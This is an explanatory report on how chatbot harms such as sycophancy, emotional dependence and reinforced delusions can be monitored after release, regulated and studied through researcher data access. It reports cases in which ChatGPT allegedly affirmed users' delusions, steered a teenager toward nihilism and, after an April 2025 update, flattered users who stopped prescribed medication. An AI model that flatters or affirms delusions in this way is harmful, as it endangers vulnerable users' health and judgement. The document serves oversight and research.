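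These explanations are compatible. Illness could have made Soelberg receptive, his growing isolation could have led him to use ChatGPT more, and ChatGPT could have made his delusions worse. If the alleged replies are genuine, ChatGPT probably reinforced the delusions at least somewhat. His estate's claim that the killings would not have happened without that reinforcement is much harder to establish.

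Even a complete log might not show whether the chatbot caused a crisis. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people with a similar history reach a violent or suicidal crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 3 in 1,000 do so with one that affirms their delusions. Among 1,000 users of that chatbot, there would be three crises, one of which the chatbot had caused. All three logs could contain the same kind of affirmation, so nobody could tell from them which crisis the chatbot caused.

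With these invented numbers, the chance that a given case would not have happened without the chatbot is (3 − 2)/3, or about 33%. That chance exceeds 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. The facts of a particular case can make it stronger or weaker than this average. No study has yet measured the rates of harm with and without the chatbot.

Other cases put the three explanations in a different order. *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* (Berg, 2026) describes a Californian who sued in July 2026 and who already had bipolar disorder when he shared his delusions with ChatGPT. The question in his case is how much worse the chatbot made an existing illness.

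Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family told LBCI, for *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), that he had no mental health problems and had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years. In January he began asking it about Stoicism, and they allege that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism. If their account is right, neither a known illness nor long-standing heavy use explains his death. But his new interest in such questions could have been an early sign of a depression that nobody around him had noticed.

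## What monitoring after release would measure

Measuring how often a chatbot harms its users, and whether an update changes that rate, requires comparable records of the system, its use and its effects for as long as people use it. Methods for collecting them are immature. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that participants knew of no trusted guidelines on what to monitor or how, and that one asked how anyone could monitor for sycophancy.

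### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the necessary information into three kinds.

| Kind of information | Illustrative example for a companion chatbot | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | How many companion apps run on a given model, and how much people in each country use them | The company that hosts the model |
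| Application usage | How many users chat for over two hours a day, and how often the chatbot agrees that their friends are to blame | The company that runs the app |
| Impacts and incidents | How many users see their friends less after six months, or reach hospital in a crisis | Users, families, doctors and researchers, if anyone |

OpenAI develops and hosts its models and also runs ChatGPT, so it holds the first two kinds for its own app. Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives its users' data, and the model's host also processes it, but customers expect the host to keep it private. When people run an openly published model on their own computers, there may be no central usage records.

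Data from different sources are much more useful when linked. Suppose a companion app's telemetry shows that late-night use doubled after a model update. A survey of the same users could show whether they now see their friends less. Integration data could show which other apps run the updated model, so researchers could check them for the same change. If the change appears in only one app, that app's design is a more likely cause than the model. Linking also raises the privacy risk, because a chat history joined to a medical record reveals more than either does alone.

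Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking companies for simple figures, such as the number of users, total use, use by region, and the purposes people use an app for, including therapy. Companies may object that these figures show competitors where demand is. Ziosi and colleagues note that industry disclosure is still limited and that companies seldom use common standards.

Information about effects is the hardest to obtain because most of it lies outside a company's systems. Companies can survey users, but one workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A provider could instead invite a random sample of new users to answer the same short questionnaire every few months about their friendships and their reliance on the chatbot. Some would drop out, but the provider could check in its telemetry whether they had used the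 chatbot differently from those who stayed.

### From a signal to a correction

Monitoring makes a product safer only if somebody acts on the results. A working cycle has six steps: detect a signal, confirm it, estimate its rate, find the cause, correct the system and check the result. After a provider updates its chatbot, for example, the signal might be reports from users that it praised them for stopping prescribed medication.

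Detection combines software and people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen messages as they arrive, slower ones that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though the share could be quite different for psychological harm.

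Staff also need a threshold for raising an alarm. If a provider normally receives 40 reports a week about medication, chance alone will produce 60 or more about once in 500 weeks. But a provider that tracks a thousand such categories, with the threshold set at 60, would get about two false alarms a week.

To confirm the signal, staff remove duplicate reports and read the conversations, with the users' permission. They also have to separate failures in ordinary use from ones that users provoked. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that people had deliberately elicited some of the alarming ChatGPT answers they posted in April 2025. Such answers show that a model can fail, but not how it behaves in ordinary use.

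Estimating the rate requires a random sample, because reported conversations are not typical. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 10,000 conversations about medication, and staff find that 40 of the 60 are real cases. They then read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one more case, which suggests that the classifier missed about ten in total. The estimate is about 50 cases in 10,000, or 0.5%, but it is rough because a fifth of it depends on a single conversation.

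Finding the cause of a problem depends on records the provider kept before anyone knew about it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping technical records, such as usage logs, together with organisational ones, such as design changes and who approved them. Staff can then give the same prompts to the old and new versions of the model and undo the changes one at a time. This may not be enough when changes interact, as OpenAI believes they did in April 2025. Testing every combination of five changes would require 32 versions.

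The provider can often make a quick correction by changing the system prompt or restoring the old version, and retrain the model later. After the correction, it has to measure the rate again in a new random sample. A fall in reports would be weak evidence of success, because staff tend to act when reports peak, and an unusual peak often falls by itself. A stronger check is to give the correction to randomly chosen users first and compare them with the rest for a few days, though a provider would struggle to justify that delay if the harm were serious. Staff should also look for side effects, such as a chatbot that now refuses to discuss medication at all.

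In April 2025, OpenAI detected and confirmed sycophancy in its model and made a first correction within days, but it has not published how often it occurred. These steps would take much longer for emotional dependence, because detection alone may require following people for months.

### Incident databases and pooled user reports

Outsiders can do some of the detection. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news reports from around the world in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to actual harm, and classes potential dangers as hazards.

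Both databases capture sycophancy and dependence poorly, because months of flattery seldom produce an event that a journalist can report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built from news over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic, diffuse harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to count a harm that one model causes to many people.

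Even for suicide and self-harm, which attract news coverage, raw counts can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

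The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all the increase, and one of them concerned OpenAI's own published statistics about suicidal users. A company that discloses more can therefore appear to cause more harm.

Dai and colleagues propose a different method, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use or are affected by a particular system report their experiences, and an administrator pools the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. Pooling matters because hundreds of similar bad experiences suggest a fault in the system, whereas one may be a fluke. The American consumer finance agency, for example, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement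 action that resulted from analysing those complaints together, though academics have found worrying patterns in them.

Pooling reports can also support suspicions that a company might otherwise dismiss. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers fared worst.

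In April 2025, widely shared examples of ChatGPT's flattery served as informal monitoring. Dai and colleagues contrast them with accounts of severe delusions posted on Reddit at about the same time. Those accounts led to no comparably quick response, and OpenAI didn't publish estimates of possible psychosis and mania until October. The difference in publicity can explain only part of the delay, because delusions are also much harder to fix than a bad update.

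A provider that runs its own reporting system can check which model version a user had and correct it, but can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply public pressure but knows little beyond what people send it. Both systems would probably miss much social sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain. Accepting reports from relatives would help, since they may notice a delusion or growing isolation before the user does. Pooled reports are therefore better at revealing an unexpected problem than at measuring how common it is.

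### Why exposure matters

The number of reports depends on the amount of use, the rate of harm and the share of harms that people report:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Suppose reports about a chatbot double from 100 to 200 in a year while its users increase from 800 million to 1.2 billion. The number of users has risen by half, so the number of reports per user has risen by only a third.

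| Illustrative figures | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Users | 800 million | 1.2 billion | +50% |
| Reports per million users | 0.125 | 0.167 | +33% |
| Harms per million users, if people report 1% of harms in both years | 12.5 | 16.7 | +33% |
| Harms per million users, if the share reported rises from 1% to 2% | 12.5 | 8.3 | −33% |

The last row could describe a year in which a widely publicised lawsuit made people more likely to report. The chatbot would have become safer even though reports doubled. Chance also matters with only 100 and 200 reports, and the true increase in the rate of reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 70%.

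The right measure of exposure depends on the harm. For a single piece of dangerous advice, the number of conversations on that subject is a sensible denominator. For dependence, which develops over time, the number of people and how long they have used the chatbot are more relevant. The choice can change the apparent trend. If reports per user rose by a third in a year while each user sent twice as many messages, reports per message would fall by a third.

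Mengesha and colleagues tried such a calculation with public data on self-harm. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million relevant conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by about two thirds, but the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%. They classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls.

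The direction is plausible, but almost everything in the estimate comes from OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning to both years and to all the main chatbots. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the 4 million is probably far too high for ordinary use. The apparent improvement largely reflects better scores on those tests, weighted by the number of users. When they allowed for rough uncertainty in their estimates, the "mitigating" classification had a probability of only 58.6%.

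### How far drug-safety surveillance is a model

Medicine has dealt with similar problems for decades. The American Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of health problems after vaccination, and analysts check whether a problem is reported unusually often for a particular vaccine. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysis of the pooled reports later helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Regulators can respond to such findings by adding a warning or, in extreme cases, withdrawing the product.

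A chatbot regulator could borrow the basic method of vaccine monitoring, which uses reports to identify possible harms and controlled comparisons to test them. But every patient gets the same vaccine, and medical records show who received it and when. A provider may change a chatbot several times a year without renaming it, and each answer depends on what the user wrote. Doctors can also test for myocarditis and know roughly how common it is without the vaccine. No such test exists for whether flattery distorted a decision, and nobody knows how many people would have made the same decision anyway.

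Many users like being flattered, whereas patients rarely enjoy side effects. Vaccines also go through randomised trials before approval, which give regulators some idea of what to expect. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update gave no warning of the sycophancy.

Monitoring a chatbot should be easier in some respects than monitoring a vaccine. The provider has a record of every answer, can randomly assign people to different versions and can restore an old one within a day, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine dose. The bigger difference is that government agencies run the vaccine monitoring system, while a chatbot's provider controls both the product and most of the evidence about it.

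### Incidents compared with legal duties

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz looked for signs of monitoring in past incidents. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, misinformation, deliberate misuse and other unsuitable cases, which left 480. They then used software to search the reports for keywords and other evidence that an organisation had done what the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary risk framework call for.

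| What the public record showed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report, where the duty would apply | 82.9% |
| Someone withdrew, suspended or recalled the system | 57.5% |
| The organisation detected the problem itself | 5.0% |

Mumtaz and colleagues used software that classed 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with Article 72, but this figure doesn't measure how many organisations broke the law. News reports about faulty systems rarely mention the company's internal monitoring, so the software would often find no evidence of monitoring that existed. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had also not yet taken effect when the incidents occurred, and many of the systems may never fall under them. The researchers have not compared the software's decisions with those of legal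 experts, and they say the coding is no substitute for a legal judgement.

Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves, the software rated 87.5% as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, against 5.3% of the other 456. Much of this gap follows from the scoring, because the software used the method of detection as part of its evidence of compliance with Article 72. The database also omits problems that companies detect and fix before the public hears of them, and there may be many. The safest finding is that outsiders discovered most of the incidents that became public.

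### What the law requires

| Law | What it covers | Monitoring or reporting duty | Does it reach sycophancy or dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | High-risk uses, such as hiring | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Not for an ordinary chatbot |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and gather information after release | Only when the harm is severe or widespread |
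| California's companion-chatbot law | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Report the number of crisis referrals each year | Suicide risk, and a small part of dependence |
| California's frontier law | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents | Almost never |

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify a method. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general chatbot that gives personal advice is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 72 will not cover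 most sycophancy even after the duties begin.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide or a psychotic episode could meet this definition if a system led to it directly or indirectly. Near misses don't count, and neither would flattery that slowly worsens someone's judgement.

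For ChatGPT and similar products, the duties on the underlying model matter more. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents, whatever people use the model for. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree, under Measure 3.5, to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback and reporting channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta has refused.

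The code addresses large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers. That clearly covers some forms of persuasion. It is doubtful that it covers a chatbot that flatters millions of people because they enjoy the flattery, since nobody has a strategy to distort their beliefs.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, comes closest to covering the harms discussed here. It took effect in January 2026 and could apply to general chatbots as well as to products such as Replika. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users they have, so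 the state could not calculate a rate from the reports. More referrals could mean more distress, more users or better detection. The law also does not require operators to measure sycophancy or adults' dependence.

The state's frontier law, Senate Bill 53, covers a much narrower range of harms. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand users who each became dependent on a chatbot would not count. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident in its own law, which takes effect in 2027.

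In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement. The Commission can demand such information without accusing a company of breaking the law. It can learn from the order what the companies already measure, but the order does not require them to measure anything new.

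## Data access for outside researchers

Suppose a provider replaces the model behind its chatbot, and a university psychologist wants to know whether the change made users more emotionally dependent. The provider could run a randomised trial on its own users, but the psychologist can only use data that the provider or users share with her, or that the law entitles her to see.

### What a study of one update needs

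| The study needs | Reason |
|---|---|
| The date on which each user got the new version | Providers may roll out an update gradually and keep the old name |
| A comparison group that did not get it | Loneliness and chatbot use also change with the seasons and the news |
| Each person's use before and after | Some people were heavy users already |
| An outcome measured outside the chat | Long sessions do not show whether someone has stopped seeing friends |

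With all four, she can compare how much each group changed. Suppose people rate their dependence from 1 to 7. Over three months, the average rating rises from 2.0 to 2.4 among those who got the update and from 2.1 to 2.3 in the comparison group. The estimated effect is (2.4 − 2.0) − (2.3 − 2.1), or 0.2 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the update. The assumption is safe if the provider chose at random who got the update first, but riskier if the comparison group uses a different chatbot, whose developer may have changed it in the same months.

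An outside researcher needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. But dependence may worsen in only a small minority of users. Detecting a rise in the share of weekly users with heightened attachment from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate, to 0.20% would take about 110,000 people in each group, and hardly anyone but the provider has records on that many.

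### What each route supplies

| Route | Version dates | Comparison group | Use before and after | Outcome outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat datasets | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Data donation | Approximate | Users of other chatbots | Yes | If donors also answer a survey |
| Research platform | Exact | Random | Only on the platform | Yes |
| Secure room at the provider | Exact | If the rollout was gradual | Yes | If linked to a survey |
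| Joint study with the provider | Exact | Random | Yes | Yes |
| Interface to telemetry | Exact | If the rollout was gradual | Grouped or sampled | No |

Strauss and colleagues describe the public chat datasets as old or too heavily aggregated. Researchers can't fill the gap by collecting public web pages, because people's conversations are private. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions and message counts for 5.76 million Character.AI chatbots, but no conversations. They also studied Reddit posts in which users called themselves addicted. Reddit's interface for researchers excluded the most recent seven months of posts, so researchers couldn't use it to study a new chatbot update right away.

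Donated histories are more useful. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans whom a data company, Measure Protocol, had paid to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. They studied when users struggle to follow an answer, but the histories are timestamped and run from July to October 2025, so another researcher could compare the same donors before and after GPT-5 launched in August.

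The data would limit that study. Only about 3,000 of the 84,600 conversations on finance and health were with Gemini, so the comparison group of Gemini users would be very small. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, the whole sample would contain about four people with heightened attachment. The researchers also received no names or other direct identifiers, so any follow-up survey would have to go through Measure Protocol.

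A research platform lets outside researchers create their own comparison groups. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) presents open-source software for studying conversations about mental health. Participants use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an interface similar to the commercial ones. Researchers can assign participants to models at random, and the software records the model version, instructions and timing of every message. Many earlier studies lack such records. In one review that Flathers and colleagues cite, only 57% of studies documented even basic settings.

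The psychologist could therefore compare an old model with a new one, as long as the developer still offers both to outside software. She would be testing the models without the rest of the product, such as ChatGPT's memory. Cloze also adds its own instructions on honesty, crises and the chatbot's persona, which researchers can't remove. These instructions protect participants but might suppress the flattery or affection that the update had introduced.

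A joint study can supply everything researchers need, but only if the provider agrees to it. The trial by OpenAI and MIT came close. According to Strauss and colleagues, such partnerships usually come with tight restrictions and require the company's approval before publication. A university could insist on registering its questions in advance and on a contractual right to publish.

The most practical design for this question would combine a survey with usage records. The provider would invite random samples of users on each version to take the survey, which the university would run. With users' consent, researchers would link their answers to their usage records in a secure room.

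### Three data feeds and three levels of access

Strauss and colleagues want a permanent system modelled on trade disclosure in financial markets. Companies with high-risk applications would provide three feeds through a secure interface.

| Feed | Contents | Use in the study of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Records of use, protected by differential privacy | Whether long or late-night sessions became more common |
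| System traces | Inputs, outputs and the steps between them | Whether a filter or another component changed along with the model |
| Model manifests | Version numbers, training methods and known limitations | When the model changed, and how |

The feeds are most valuable in combination, because a researcher could then connect a change in behaviour to a particular version of the model.

Access would depend on who was asking. Verified academics would get samples of limited size. Accredited auditors would see more but would have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Regulators would have subpoena-like powers to demand records.

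These levels of access are better suited to studying frequent problems than rare ones. If an academic sample were limited to 10,000 users, about 15 would show heightened attachment. An auditor might see enough cases but be unable to publish the details. Letting academics oversample heavy users would help, provided they also knew how common such users were overall.

Strauss and colleagues expect the technical work to be modest, since monitoring tools such as OpenTelemetry and LangSmith already store traces in similar formats. That is plausible for the file formats, but vetting applicants, protecting privacy and answering researchers' questions would probably take far more work. Providers would also have to decide which customers' data to include. Strauss and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Clio studies leave out businesses that build on its models. Those businesses include some makers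 of companion apps.

None of the three feeds contains an outcome measured outside the chat. The psychologist couldn't add one by matching the event logs to her own survey, because differential privacy is meant to stop anyone from picking out a person's record. She would have to link the logs to the survey in a secure room before the provider applied differential privacy.

### Privacy methods and the detail they cost

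The simplest way to protect users' privacy is to delete names, addresses and account numbers. This leaves researchers nearly all the detail, but a conversation about a rare illness and a divorce in a small town may still identify the user. Reporting only on groups above a minimum size, as Clio does, is safer, but it hides rare harms.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to results. The idea is that a published result should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. For every person and every possible result:

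P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much a result may reveal about any one person. At ε = 1, including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, in either direction. If each person adds at most one to a count, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1.

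That much noise is negligible for a single count, but each new result about the same people uses up part of the allowance. Suppose a provider publishes weekly counts for a year from a sample of a million users and wants a total ε of 1. Each week then gets 1/52 of the allowance, and the typical noise rises to about 74 people.

| Illustrative group | True count | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|
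| All users with heightened attachment | 1,500 | 5% |
| Those in one age group | 150 | 49% |
| Those in one age group and one region | 15 | 490% |

A rise from 1,500 to 1,600 after an update would be about as large as the noise in the difference between two weekly counts. If the psychologist asked for only two counts, one before the update and one after, that noise would shrink to about 4 people. Choosing the questions in advance therefore preserves much more detail than publishing a running series.

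Differential privacy suits counts but not transcripts, because enough noise to hide who wrote a conversation would also make it useless for judging whether the chatbot had flattered its user. To read real exchanges, researchers need a secure room, which is usually a protected computer system rather than a physical place. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe such systems as giving researchers access without transmitting any data to them. Secure rooms lose little detail, but research in them is slower because someone normally has to check every result before it leaves the system.

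Data access for outside researchers can work on a large scale. The French committee that oversees confidential statistics handles nearly 750 requests a year and opens 579 administrative sources to researchers, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

### Objections to opening the records

Someone who told a chatbot about an affair did not agree to take part in research, and their spouse did not agree to share anything. A public notice and a chance to opt out may be enough for simple counts with strong privacy protection. Researchers should ask each user before reading conversations or linking them to a survey, as Wang and colleagues' data supplier did. Asking biases the sample, because the most dependent users may be unusually willing or unwilling to share. The provider could help by publishing how users who agreed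 differ from everyone else in age and amount of use.

Consent does not prevent re-identification. Kieserman and colleagues worried that readers could identify members of a small Reddit community about chatbot addiction, so they mixed its posts with similar ones from larger forums. This made individuals harder to identify, but it also meant the researchers could not describe that community separately. No method eliminates the risk, so sensitive conversations belong in a secure room even with the names removed.

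The study of dependence needs the date of the update and a general description of what changed, such as "more weight on user ratings". Strauss and colleagues' manifests would also include training methods, but the study doesn't need those, and companies have a fair case for treating them as trade secrets.

Researchers can also abuse their access. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an academic's quiz app. Chat histories could be even more valuable to a campaign, since they record what people fear and which arguments persuade them. The risk of abuse is a good reason to check applicants' funding, keep raw data in a secure room and punish misuse, but a weaker reason to leave the data solely with companies, which have commercial uses for the same information.

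### Safe harbours for companies and researchers

Companies' main objection to sharing data is probably the risk of lawsuits. Detailed logs can reveal manipulation or leaks of private information, so Strauss and colleagues consider it economically rational for companies to keep them secret. They propose a safe harbour, a legal or contractual promise not to penalise good-faith research or disclosure.

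They take the suspicious activity report as their model. American banks must tell a government agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, about transactions that may be illegal. The law protects banks and their staff from civil liability for reports made in good faith, and penalises banks that fail to report. It also forbids banks to reveal that a report exists.

The comparison works for what a provider tells a regulator. It fits research less well, because the bank's reports stay secret and the law protects the institution that files them. The psychologist wants to publish her findings and needs protection herself.

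It is harder to decide how far a company's legal protection should go. If sharing logs prevented anyone from using them in court, a family suing over a suicide could lose its best evidence, and a company could share damaging records just to keep them out of court. Under a narrower rule, nobody could sue the company for giving data to an approved researcher, but courts could still order it to produce the original records. Companies would have less reason to fear sharing data, though a critical study could still prompt a lawsuit.

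Researchers need protection because a provider's terms of use may forbid them to run automated tests or collect web pages. A company could close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. A safe harbour would prevent this if they followed set rules, such as reporting security flaws privately and collecting no more personal data than they needed. It should not cover anyone who publishes users' names.

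European regulators have already limited companies' power over some research. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaking the EU's Digital Services Act. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that Republicans on a US House committee made the Commission's reasons public the next month by posting the decision. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, refuse researchers because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping (automated collection of web pages) by contract. These limits help researchers who study the largest platforms' public pages, but they are not a general safe harbour for testing chatbots.

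### What EU law gives researchers

According to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026), Article 40 of the Digital Services Act created the first legal right for independent researchers to obtain platform data in the public interest. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Researchers must be studying "systemic risks" to people in the EU, which include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, so a study of emotional dependence should qualify.

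| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers at a research organisation |
| Who receives the application | The company | A national regulator |
| Main conditions | No commercial interest, disclosed funding, data security, no more data than necessary | The same, plus free publication of the results |

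The public route offers little data on chatbots because most conversations are private. The non-public route could cover much more. Ohme and Seiling give the example of exposure logs, which record what each user saw. A Commission official quoted by Alliancy also mentioned the results of tests on algorithms. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be A/B tests, so the psychologist could ask for the results of those the provider had already run on the update.

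Companies should also publish catalogues of the data they hold and give approved researchers documentation such as changelogs, which could provide the version dates. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. The company may then ask for changes. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, but they can lead to stricter security conditions.

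### Whether the law reaches ChatGPT's conversations

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under these rules on 31 August 2026 (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the requirements, but referred only to "ChatGPT search" as the regulated service (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, 2026).

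That wording matters for research on dependence because a person who confides in ChatGPT usually doesn't need a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging, a precedent that could favour a narrow reading.

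A wider reading is also defensible. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can examine related systems where applicable. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as such a system, since the law makes providers assess the risks of their service and its related systems together. The same model produces both kinds of answer in the same window, so separating them would be somewhat artificial. But the question remains open until a regulator or court decides, so the psychologist would be wise to explain in her application how the data she wants relate to search.

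Article 40 may not cover smaller companion services at all. Kieserman and colleagues put Character.AI's active users at over 20 million, far below the threshold even if all of them lived in the EU. The article therefore leaves out some products that people choose specifically for companionship.

### The first applications

Vetted access has started slowly. Researchers could apply from late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had yet obtained any data.

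One research team applied for TikTok data on the first possible day and was refused about 80 working days later, as the team recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which is also responsible for ChatGPT, found that the application failed five of seven conditions, partly because the team had not adequately proved its status, commercial independence or data security. Two of the team's members had taken part in an earlier pilot on these procedures, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

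AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, applied in the first week for data on whether people still visit websites after reading Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine said the group was already using its vetted access for this work, which suggests the process had begun to produce results.

Eighty working days is about sixteen weeks. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, another update would probably arrive before the psychologist got a decision on her application to study the previous one. She could still study the earlier update if the provider had kept the records, and should ask the provider to preserve them when she applies.

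She would also have to trust records the company had produced about itself. The Commission official quoted by Alliancy recommended checking such data against other sources, including transparency reports and court documents. For a chatbot, she could check more directly if a few hundred users gave her their exported chat histories and agreed to let her find their records in the secure room. She could then see whether messages or version changes were missing from the company's records.
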